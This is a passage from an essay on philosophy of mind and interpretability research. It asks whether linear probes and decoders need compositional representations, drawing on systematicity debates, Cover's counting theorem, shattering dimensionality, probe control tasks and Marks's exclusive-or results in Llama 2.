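The philosopher Gareth Evans had made a similar claim about thought in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which he called the generality constraint. As *The generality of particular thought* (2010) states it, someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, a is H and so on, and that b is F, c is F and so on, for some reasonable range of alternatives. If Mia can think that the cat is hungry, and has the concepts of a dog and of being asleep, she must be able to think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep.

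Evans meant this constraint as a condition on having thoughts at all, while Fodor and Pylyshyn present systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory should explain. On Evans's view, a creature that could use a state only in response to hungry cats would not be thinking that the cat is hungry. But the constraint concerns what a thinker can think. Evans explained the structure of a thought in terms of the thinker's abilities, such as the ability to think about the cat and the ability to think of something as hungry. This doesn't require a separate internal item for each ability. For example, two people may both be able to add and multiply, although one uses an abacus and the other uses pencil and paper.

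Philosophers have also used the constraint for more than one purpose. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) notes that some versions are equivalent to systematicity and warns that arguments go wrong when they don't make clear which version they use. Grzankowski accepts Evans's view that thoughts must have a kind of structure, but distinguishes that structure from the format of the vehicle. On his account, a picture can have the same kind of content as a sentence but differs from it in its vehicle.

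An argument from the constraint to structured vehicles needs a further step, which Martin Davies supplied in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991). The paper starts from the commonsense picture of thoughts, concepts and inference. Someone who has the concept of chasing will infer from "cats chase dogs" that cats move, and from "birds chase cats" that birds move. According to Davies, having the concept requires these inferences to have a common cause in the thinker, so a person with a separate mechanism for each inference would reach the right conclusions without having the concept.

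If a single mechanism produces all these inferences, the states that trigger it must share a property it can respond to. That property corresponds to the concept of chasing and has effects in the thinker, so Davies counts it as syntactic. The same reasoning applies to the other concepts, which gives a system of inner states with syntactic structure. He concludes that there is at least an apparent tension between connectionism and our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers.

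Davies's argument is weakest in the step from a common property to a language of thought. Suppose that the vectors for all thoughts about chasing lie on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so that w·h + b is positive for them and negative for other thoughts. A later unit that computes this score can then trigger every inference about movement. The vectors share a causally relevant property that corresponds to the concept, as Davies's argument requires. But they need not contain a common piece or be built by a rule from the vectors for cats and dogs. The argument therefore supports the claim that vehicles have common properties more strongly than the claim that they have parts.

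### Possible worlds and maps

Robert Stalnaker rejects an assumption that both sides have shared so far, that the contents of thoughts are structured like sentences. He takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that are compatible with the belief. The members of the set are worlds, so neither cats nor the concept of a cat is a constituent of what someone believes about cats.

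Suppose that the only open questions are whether cats chase dogs and whether dogs chase cats. There are four possibilities. A simple vehicle could have one coordinate for each, set to 1 if the possibility is still open and to 0 if the system has ruled it out. In the order "both", "only cats chase dogs", "only dogs chase cats" and "neither", the beliefs are:

cats chase dogs: (1, 1, 0, 0)

dogs chase cats: (1, 0, 1, 0)

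both of these: (1, 0, 0, 0).

Here aRb and bRa are available together, as systematicity requires, but no coordinate stands for cats, dogs or chasing. The vehicle for the conjunction doesn't contain the vehicle for either conjunct, because it has fewer 1s than either. A linear readout can still recover who chases whom. The score 0.5 − h₃ − h₄ is positive for the first and third vectors, which both encode the belief that cats chase dogs, and negative for the second.

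This vehicle would be impractical on a larger scale. With five kinds of animal, there are 20 possible chasings between different kinds and 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations of them. But Stalnaker's view is about contents and does not require such a vehicle. It has a different, well-known problem. All mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on his view "2 + 2 = 4" and "7 is prime" have the same content, and someone who believed one would automatically believe the other.

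David Lewis, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, suggested that belief might work like a map. Suppose a map has town A at (0, 0), town B at (0, 3) and town C at (4, 0), where the second coordinate gives the position to the north. The map represents B as north of A, since B's second coordinate is larger, but it has marks only for the towns and none for "north of". C is 4 from A and 5 from B. Moving C to (4, 3) changes those distances to 5 and 4, so a single change alters several things that the map represents. On the map view, a person's beliefs similarly need not divide into separate items that each carry one proposition.

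Maps are also systematic, since anyone who can use the marks to show that B is north of A can use them to show that A is north of B. This explanation of systematicity differs from the one Fodor and Pylyshyn thought was the only one available, although it still relies on parts, the marks for the towns. The map view is a serious alternative to sentences in the head, but maps are still structured vehicles.

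*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses how to find out an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, and allows for all of these views. Chalmers thinks a list of active concepts is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". But he says the project does not require a language of thought, and that systems not built around beliefs and desires can still have them. He also counts map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of places, as attitudes in a generalised sense.

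His claim fits with the usual theories of what gives a state its content. Chalmers groups many of their principles under two headings, information, on which a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and use, on which it represents whatever the behaviour it drives is directed at. Neither kind of principle refers to the state's constituents. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees, and have the goal of making it 70, without having a part that stands for the concept of temperature.

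The thermostat also shows how little Chalmers requires for a system to have a generalised attitude. It can represent only temperatures, so it would not meet the generality constraint, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would hardly count it as a thinker. His claim is more controversial for a system that has beliefs about cats, dogs and chasing in every combination. Someone who accepts the systematicity argument could agree that attributing beliefs to such a system doesn't presuppose a language of thought, and still hold that the system must have one.

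### A network that stored sixteen propositions

Chalmers notes one dissenting paper, Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), which argues that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, people don't have beliefs. Its argument is about whether whole beliefs are separate from one another, rather than about the parts of a single belief.

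They say common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have contents and cause other beliefs and actions. They call this propositional modularity. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may have two sets of beliefs, one about a hotel and one about a train, that would each let him infer that the butler is lying, and it makes sense to ask which set he used.

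Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs encoded the animal and the last eight the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" was 11001100 00001111. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged two propositions it had not seen in training, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

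The input code has separate parts for animals and features, but the stored information does not divide this way. Each answer depends on many weights, which also contribute to the answers for many other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "makes no sense to ask" whether the stored representation of one proposition played a role in a particular answer. They also trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable piece corresponded to the new proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they find nothing in the weights that all networks storing this information would have in common.

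They conclude that if the best theory of human memory is a network like this one, and it describes the mind itself rather than its hardware, then beliefs do not exist, just as the caloric fluid once thought to be in hot objects does not exist. They take no position on whether the condition is true.

One reply is that the separate vehicles are patterns of activation in the hidden layer. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). If every proposition produces its own pattern, each pattern can serve as a separate vehicle. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last longer than these patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. A critic could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and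 colleagues reply that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is idle, whereas one of Clouseau's two sets of beliefs can be active without the other. They concede that somebody might yet discover a hidden way of separating the propositions, which would seriously undermine their argument.

The hidden-unit reply does seem to fail as an account of stored belief. But a decoder works on activations, so it doesn't matter for decoding that they are short-lived. Chalmers distinguishes currently active beliefs, which a network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would encode in its weights. The argument of Ramsey and colleagues is mostly about inactive beliefs.

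In their own network, a linear readout of the four hidden values can decode whether a proposition is true, even though the designers chose the network because no unit stands for any proposition. The output unit does this by taking a weighted sum of the hidden values, adding a constant, and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1. A linear readout of the sixteen inputs could not judge the propositions correctly. Its score would be the sum of an amount for the animal, an amount for the feature and a constant. The amount for dogs would have to be higher than the amount for fish, because dogs have legs and fish do not, but it would also have to be lower, because fish have fins and dogs do not.

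The animal and the feature may not be readable from the same four numbers. Training rewarded only the right verdict, so it didn't require the network to represent "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" differently. If two propositions had exactly the same hidden pattern, no decoder could tell them apart from that layer.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that the network has no separate piece for each proposition, but denies that this prevents a stored proposition from having effects. The inference works only if a representation must be a separate piece to cause anything, and she finds no argument for that assumption. She compares the case to sickle cell anaemia, where molecular geneticists can say that a gene causes the condition even if the chemical structure that realises the gene has no special place in the laws of biochemistry. In her view, common-sense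 psychology describes what beliefs do and leaves open how the brain realises them. She also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J, which completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They traced the answer to certain activations in the middle layers. Adjusting the weights there can make the model complete the sentence with "Rome" instead, and the edited model also generates advice to fly to Rome to visit the tower. But it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The stored fact is separate enough to change without retraining the whole model, which counts against the strongest claims of Ramsey and colleagues. It is also more closely tied to particular wording than an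 ordinary belief would be.

### From thinking to decoding

The systematicity argument and the argument about decoding have similar conclusions:

- Systematic thought needs structured vehicles.
- Decoding structured contents needs structured vehicles.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue only that structured thoughts need structured vehicles. Their evidence is that certain abilities always occur together, and they propose structured vehicles to explain why. Decoding requires only that the vehicles of different contents differ in some way the decoder can use, whatever else the system can represent.

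A decoder can recover structured contents from something that is not a systematic thinker. So even if systematic thinkers need structured vehicles, we cannot conclude that decoding needs them on the grounds that it works only on systematic thinkers. Suppose an animal has a single neuron that fires when a hawk is above it, and no way of representing that it is above a hawk. A researcher who records from the neuron can decode that the hawk is above the animal. This content has the form aRb, and the animal cannot represent bRa. The numbered list of sentences about cats and dogs is another example.

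The converse is also doubtful, at least if decoding has to be feasible for human researchers. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that evidence about the brain rules out the classical language of thought, in which vehicles are digital symbols like those in a computer. He accepts a nonclassical version for some human thinking, in which vehicles mirror some of the structure of natural language but are not digital. He also holds that neural representations in general are compositional, because simpler ones, such as the activity of single neurons, make up more complex ones. But he warns that an outside observer may struggle to break the content of some complex patterns into parts that make sense. If he is right, a vehicle can have structure that does little to help a decoder.

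A more plausible connecting premise concerns the decoder's abilities. Suppose a decoder trained on a few hundred sentences correctly reads thousands of unseen combinations, "dogs chase cats" as reliably as "cats chase dogs". Its abilities are then systematic, and one could argue in the style of Fodor and Pylyshyn that only vehicles with matching parts would explain this. If the parts have to be present in the vehicle, the Gödel code is a counterexample, since its numerals contain no words but a reader can still decode new sentences from them. The example does not rule out a weaker premise, that systematic decoding requires a general rule connecting the vehicles of whole thoughts with the vehicles or codes of their parts. Factoring a number recovers a sentence only if such a rule produced the number.

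## Decoding concepts from vehicles without compositional structure

In much probing research, a decoder succeeds if it assigns the correct label to every input in a given set, and it does not have to read new sentences. In this weak sense, a linear readout can decode almost any concept from vehicles with no compositional structure, if the vehicles have enough dimensions.

### One axis for each object

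Suppose a network represents only four objects, and its code has a separate axis for each:

red circle: (1, 0, 0, 0)

red square: (0, 1, 0, 0)

blue circle: (0, 0, 1, 0)

blue square: (0, 0, 0, 1).

The vectors for the two red objects share no nonzero coordinate. They are √2 apart, as are any two vectors in this code, including those for the red circle and the blue square. So nothing in the code marks the two red objects as alike.

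A linear readout can still detect red. With w = (1, 1, 0, 0) and b = −0.5, the score is 0.5 for both red objects and −0.5 for both blue ones. With the same b, the weights (1, 0, 1, 0) detect circles, and (1, 0, 0, 1) detect "red circle or blue square", which few people would call a concept. There are 16 ways to label four objects yes or no, and a linear readout can reproduce any of them with b = 0 and a weight of 1 on each axis whose object is labeled yes and −1 on each axis whose object is labeled no. Such a readout is a lookup table written as weights, and it groups the two red objects together because the researcher's labels do.

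This code is the tensor product of a vector for colour and a vector for shape, but that alone doesn't make it compositional. With red = (1, 0) and circle = (1, 0), red ⊗ circle has a single 1, in the position for red circles. A similar description fits every code for these objects, even four vectors picked at random, because in the formula h = W(f ⊗ r) each column of W can be the vector for one object. W is then a list of the vehicles and gives no way to predict one from the others. The readouts also work for random vectors if the four are linearly independent, since some w then gives every object the score its label requires. A probe trained on only three of the objects would have no basis for classifying the fourth, but the weak sense of decoding does not require it to.

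An additive code, which has matching parts, does worse by this weak standard than the code without them, because it supports fewer distinctions. If the first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for circle and −1 for square, the objects lie at the corners of a square. Colour and shape can each be read from one coordinate, but no linear readout detects "red circle or blue square". Red would have to raise the score among circles and lower it among squares, which is the same obstacle as for the inputs to the network of Ramsey and colleagues. This holds for any additive code, however many dimensions it has.

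### How many labellings a flat boundary allows

The inputs that a linear readout scores above zero lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is a point on a line, a line in a plane, and so on. A labelling is linearly separable if some flat boundary has all the yes cases on one side and all the no cases on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the separable labellings of N points in d dimensions. For a readout with a constant term, the number is

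2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The points have to be in general position, which here means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. In a plane, for example, no three points may lie on a line. Points scattered at random almost always satisfy this.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one point at a time. For any separable labelling of the existing points, the new point can have at least one label, depending on which side of the boundary it falls. It can have either label only if some separating boundary passes through it, in which case shifting the boundary slightly puts the point on one side or the other. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one less degree of freedom, so the new point increases the number of separable labellings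 by the number for the existing points in d − 1 dimensions.

If N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2 to the power N, the total number of possible labellings. Four objects therefore need only three dimensions, one fewer than the code above uses. In two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the objects are at the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are "red circle or blue square" and its opposite.

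The numbered list of sentences about cats and dogs is the case of three points in one dimension. A linear readout can produce 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible labellings. It can't produce the two that separate the middle line, where dogs do the chasing, from the others. If the vehicle has a second coordinate, the square of the line number, the three vectors become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The readout 4h₁ − h₂ − 3.5 then gives −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which has the correct sign for every line. The extra coordinate adds no information, and no part of the vehicle stands for dogs.

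As points are added, the proportion of separable labellings eventually falls. It is exactly half when there are twice as many points as adjustable weights in the readout, so Cover describes the readout as having a capacity of two patterns per weight. This capacity is large in present-day networks. The language model Llama 2 13B has activation vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer could fit any labelling of 5,121 inputs in general position, and about half of all possible labellings of 10,242.

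This is why researchers test probes on inputs held out of training. Cover also found that, with random labels, the training points seldom determine the label of a new point until there are a great many of them. His formula implies that in a high-dimensional space with four training points per dimension, boundaries that correctly separate the training points still disagree about roughly a third of new points. He left aside the possibility that points cluster by category. Such clustering is a likely reason when a probe does well on held-out inputs.

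### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings and have developed a measure for it. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) define shattering dimensionality in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* as the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all ways of dividing the experimental conditions into two equal groups. Four objects allow three such divisions: by colour, by shape, and the red circle and blue square against the other two. The one-axis code has the highest possible value because a linear decoder gets all three right. The square arrangement has a lower value. If the red objects formed one tight cluster and the blue objects another, only colour would be decodable and the value would be close to chance.

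Bernardi and colleagues trained monkeys on four images. For each image, the correct action was either to hold or to release a button, and that action either was or was not rewarded. These rules all changed at once from time to time, without warning, which gave two contexts and eight conditions. Eight conditions can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways, and only three of these splits correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action. A linear classifier could decode these three and many of the others from the activity of neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a population with a random pattern for every condition would have maximal shattering dimensionality, so the context would be decodable even though the patterns within a context had nothing in common.

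Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, found a similar pattern in a task where an image told the monkey either to look at the same target as before or to switch. There were again eight conditions, and four of the 35 divisions corresponded to task variables, such as the rule and the shape of the image. Using 205 neurons from one monkey, they could decode almost all 35 divisions while the image was on the screen. The rule was among them, but being decodable did not by itself distinguish it from the unnamed divisions.

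High shattering dimensionality may be useful to an animal or a network, since a single downstream unit can then learn many different responses to the same activity. But it also makes successful decoding of one concept weak evidence about how that concept is represented. Research on language models uses a related quantity, manifold capacity. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) explains it in terms of projecting the activations at random into fewer and fewer dimensions to find how many are needed to separate one class from the rest. Capacity is higher when fewer dimensions are needed for a given number of classes.

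*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked capacity while models solved nested logical problems step by step. Each intermediate answer became more separable as the model reached that part of the problem and less separable soon after. The paper distinguishes between information that a trained linear probe can recover and information that the activations hold in this well-separated form. A successful probe on a later token would therefore not show that the answer was still well separated.

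### Probes trained on random labels

Even when language models were much smaller, there was a practical worry that a probe might have only memorised labels instead of finding a concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always be an adverb and "dog" always a determiner. Because the tags follow no other pattern, a probe can do well on held-back sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

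They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was barely better than the linear probe at predicting parts of speech, but far better at predicting random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that ELMo sorts words that way. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made memorising harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. ELMo cannot have learned these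 tags, since Hewitt and Liang made them up after it was trained, but words can be told apart by their ELMo vectors well enough for a linear readout to attach arbitrary labels to most of them, much as it can in the one-axis code.

The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but less selective, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy came from how easily the probe could identify individual words there.

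Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but criticised this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best possible model for the control task memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for words it has not seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This probe was the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone.

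Hewitt and Liang's figures support that doubt. With the same kind of linear probe, accuracy on the random tags works out at 71.2% on the first layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% on a version of the network with an untrained middle, so the vehicles clearly affect accuracy too. Selectivity is probably best read as a measure of how much easier it is to decode the real concept than an arbitrary labelling of the same vectors.

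Control tasks have become standard, and Barez and colleagues include them in their survey as a baseline for probe performance. Researchers now also design them to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so position cannot explain all of their success. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and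 1 is perfect.

### Exclusive-ors in a language model

Unlike random tags, which have to be memorised word by word, some labels follow a simple rule but are ones a language model has no obvious reason to compute. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks tested labels of this kind, using the exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. "Red circle or blue square", for instance, is the exclusive-or of red and square. Another researcher had suggested that if a language model represents two features linearly, their exclusive-or will also be linearly readable. Marks thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it.

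Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He took the vector at the final full stop from layer 14 of Llama 2 13B and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements. One target was the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", meaning whether exactly one of them occurred in the text. With 2,400 training vectors of 5,120 numbers, a linear probe could probably have fitted any labels on the training set, so only the remaining 20% provided a real test. The exclusive-or probes were perfect or very nearly perfect on that 20%. Marks got the same result with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

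These accuracies should be compared with 75%, which a linear probe can reach without detecting the exclusive-or, as long as the two features are readable. A probe that detects whether "Alice", "not" or both are present is wrong only when both are, which is a quarter of the time. Another researcher made a preliminary attempt to repeat the experiment with product reviews and a different model, and reported over 90% for the separate features but at most 75% for the exclusive-or. This suggests that the effect may not occur in every model or for every pair of features.

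If it is common, it creates a problem for probes trained on narrow data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth only on statements by Bob. On these, "true" and "true exclusive-or Alice" have identical labels. On statements by Alice they have opposite labels. Let the three coordinates of a vector be truth, Alice and their exclusive-or, with 1 for yes and −1 for no:

Bob, true: (1, −1, 1)

Bob, false: (−1, −1, −1)

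Alice, true: (1, 1, −1)

Alice, false: (−1, 1, 1).

Training on Bob's statements gives the weights (1, 0, 1), because the first and third coordinates separate true from false equally well. The probe then scores Bob's statements 2 and −2 but gives both of Alice's statements 0, so it cannot distinguish them. The speaker did not vary in the training data, so the researcher had no correlation between truth and speaker to worry about. To rule out this failure in advance, the training data would have to vary in every feature that could combine with truth. With 20 features, there are more than a million exclusive-ors of two or more features.

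Probes often generalise better than this. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, though probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Probes probably generalise better because the exclusive-or is present but weak. If its coordinate is ±0.5 instead of ±1, training gives weights proportional to (1, 0, 0.5), and the scores are ±1.25 for Bob and ±0.75 for Alice, so every answer is still right, but with a smaller margin. The equal-strength code puts all four points the same distance apart, like the one-axis code, while the weaker version forms a distorted square. Bernardi and colleagues note that such a shape can make all divisions readable and still allow good generalisation. Marks also found that "Alice" and "not" accounted for much more of the variation in the activations than their exclusive-or did.

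Researchers disagree about why the exclusive-or is there. It seems to depend on something the model learned in training. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, "Alice" and "not" could still be decoded, but their exclusive-or did no better than the 75% baseline. This counts against the exclusive-or being an accident of passing vectors through many nonlinear layers. The model might learn to compute exclusive-ors because they let a single later unit respond to any combination of the two features. But computing them for every pair of features would take a lot of resources, and it is unclear how some of them, such as "true exclusive-or banana", would be useful.

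Marks gave most weight to a third explanation, that the exclusive-or is a by-product of other computations. If some part of the vector responds to the conjunction "a and b", the exclusive-or is simply

a + b − 2 × (a and b),

with 1 for true and 0 for false. Many features that each correlate a little with the conjunction could serve the same purpose, as could interference that makes the vector for one feature slightly different when the other is present. There is some theoretical support for the idea that conjunctions are cheap. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a single layer that computes the conjunctions of many pairs of features with far fewer neurons than conjunctions. This shows what a network could do, and leaves open whether Llama does it.

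*Compressed Computation* (2025), a later study of a small network, takes up Marks's observation and calculates the weights a readout needs to recover a basic feature and an exclusive-or from the same groups of neurons. Both could be read, but the exclusive-or needed weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Most researchers train probes with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, so training tends to favour the basic feature. Similarly, in the example with Alice and Bob, a coordinate of ±0.5 needs twice the weight of a coordinate of ±1 to give the same score. The result makes it less puzzling that probes generalise, but it comes from a toy model, and an exclusive-or can make a probe less reliable without dominating it.

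### What a limited probe shows

A probe's success is more informative when the probe is restricted. By Cover's formula, a linear probe can produce fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of the possible two-class labellings of 100 points in general position in 10 dimensions. If it separates 100 conditions there, the geometry of the vehicles strongly favours that division. The same accuracy in 5,120 dimensions would be uninformative without held-back data or a control.

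What counts as readable depends on how the probe is restricted. The line number n and the pair (n, n²) carry the same information, but only the pair allows a linear readout to pick out line 2. Using only linear probes assumes that a concept in a usable format has a flat boundary. One reason to assume this is that units in the next layer begin by taking weighted sums of the same coordinates. But a network with several layers remaining can also use information in other formats. Hewitt and Liang found that neural network probes were still the most accurate at recovering which word depends on which in a sentence, even after tuning for selectivity, and concluded that simpler probes miss some of ELMo's information about syntax. Regularisation adds the assumption that the concept accounts for a large share of the variation. Dropping every restriction doesn't solve the problem, and it creates other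 problems in causal analysis.

The restriction also makes the result depend on the data. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming a feature is linearly represented should specify the model, layer, feature and input distribution, and that the claim should hold if some linear readout has a small enough average error on that distribution. By this definition, the probe trained only on Bob's statements correctly shows that truth is linearly readable in statements by Bob.

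A code can be linearly readable without being additive. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the features determine the activations by a linear rule, from linear accessibility, in which linear probes can recover the features. Colour and shape are accessible in the one-axis code, but it is not additive. The red circle and blue square together include both colours and both shapes, as do the other two objects, so an additive code would give both pairs the same vector sum. In the one-axis code, the sums are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Marks's result counts against additivity in the same way. If "Alice" and "not" each added a fixed vector to whatever else was there, the probe's average score would be the same whether or not the exclusive-or was true, so the probe could not have been nearly perfect.

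A highly selective probe does not establish whether the vehicle is compositional. Imagine 100 objects, one for each combination of two colours and 50 shapes, each represented by a vector with ten coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the other nine are arbitrary numbers chosen separately for every object. A linear readout detects red perfectly and fails on almost every random labelling of the objects, so the vectors for the red objects share the kind of property that Davies's argument requires. But nobody could work out the vector for the red triangle from the vectors for the blue triangle and the other red objects.

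## Decoding concepts in unseen combinations

In the code for 100 objects, a readout for red trained on most of the objects would probably work on the rest. But a readout for triangles would have no basis for recognising a red triangle if the only triangle in its training data were blue.

A stronger sense of decoding requires readouts for every concept to work on combinations missing from their training data. If a network assigns each object a separate random vector, readouts can meet this standard only by luck. Unseen combinations are therefore the best reason to think that decoding needs compositional representations, but working out how much structure decoding them requires takes some care.

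### Leaving one object out

Suppose a researcher trains a colour readout on the red circle, the red square and the blue circle, then tests it on the blue square. Many flat boundaries separate the red training objects from the blue one. A common choice is the maximum-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest objects on each side. It bisects, at right angles, the shortest line from the blue circle to the line segment joining the two red objects. By convention, the nearest objects on either side score 1 and −1.

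In the one-axis code, the closest red point to the blue circle is halfway between the two red objects, at (½, ½, 0, 0). The readout is

⅔h₁ + ⅔h₂ − 4⁄3 h₃ + ⅓.

This gives 1 for both red objects and −1 for the blue circle. The blue square, (0, 0, 0, 1), has zeros in all three coordinates the readout uses, so its score is the constant, +⅓, and the readout wrongly classifies it as red. The constant is positive only because two of the three training objects were red.

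In the additive code, the first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for circle and −1 for square. The closest red point to the blue circle is the red circle. The readout is h₁, which correctly gives the blue square a score of −1.

Whether the code is additive or the concepts are only decodable matters more when concepts have many values. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that if the code is additive, two combinations for each concept value can be enough for perfect generalisation. If the concepts are only decodable, training may have to include every combination.

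### A theorem about unseen combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what the vectors must be like if this kind of test is to succeed whichever combinations the researcher leaves out. They consider k concepts, such as colour and shape, and assume that the network has one vector for every combination of values. A rule determines which sets of combinations are valid for training. They then state three requirements:

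- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, some region of activation space makes the readouts return exactly that combination.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any valid training set are right about every combination.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different valid sets give the same probabilities for the values of each concept, on every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but Uselis and colleagues list divisibility separately because it limits how many concepts a space can hold.

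The theorem covers k concepts with two values each and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard way to train a yes-or-no probe. It applies under either of two rules for which training sets are valid. Under the first, the valid sets are all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Under the second, they are all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With colour and shape, both rules allow any three of the four objects. If the three requirements hold under either rule, the code must be additive, and the difference vectors for different concepts must be at right angles. The difference vector for colour is the change in the code when a blue object becomes red.

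The proof uses a known result that gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the boundary towards the maximum-margin one, if the training data are linearly separable. For two concepts, the idea is as follows:

1. If the blue circle is the only blue object in the training set, it is the closest blue object to the boundary, so it scores exactly −1. The same is true of the blue square when it is the only blue object, and each red object scores 1 when it is the only red one. By stability, all these colour readouts are the same readout. So every blue object scores −1 and every red object scores 1, whatever its shape. The shape readout likewise depends only on shape.
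2. The shortest line from the blue circle to the red objects might end partway between the red circle and the red square, in which case following it would lower the score for "circle". The shortest line from the red circle to the blue objects has the same length and the opposite direction, because both come from the same colour readout. Following that line would therefore raise the score for "circle". But the red circle already has the highest circle score that any point between the blue objects can have. So neither line can change the shape score, and each must run straight between the two circles.
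3. The same argument applies to the squares, again with the same colour readout. Changing blue to red therefore adds the same vector to a circle as to a square, which makes the code additive.
4. Changing the shape does not affect the colour score, so the difference vector for shape is at right angles to the colour weights, and these point the same way as the difference vector for colour.

The converse also holds. If the code is additive and the difference vectors are at right angles to each other, training under either rule meets all three requirements. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs of objects that differ only in colour, so any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 objects includes both members of at least one pair. No red object is closer to a blue one than these two are to each other, so every valid training set gives the same colour readout.

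Uselis and colleagues also show that k concepts need at least k dimensions. If each concept has two values, decoding them takes k flat boundaries that together divide the space into 2ᵏ regions. Three concepts therefore need eight regions, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven. The minimum does not depend on the number of values per concept, because a single coordinate can hold any number of values in order. The bound is consistent with superposition, which represents more concepts than dimensions by relying on few concepts being present at once.

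### How much depends on the assumptions

Exact stability is the most demanding assumption, and transfer is possible without it. Take the additive code and append a weak exclusive-or as a third coordinate:

red circle: (1, 1, 0.5)

red square: (1, −1, −0.5)

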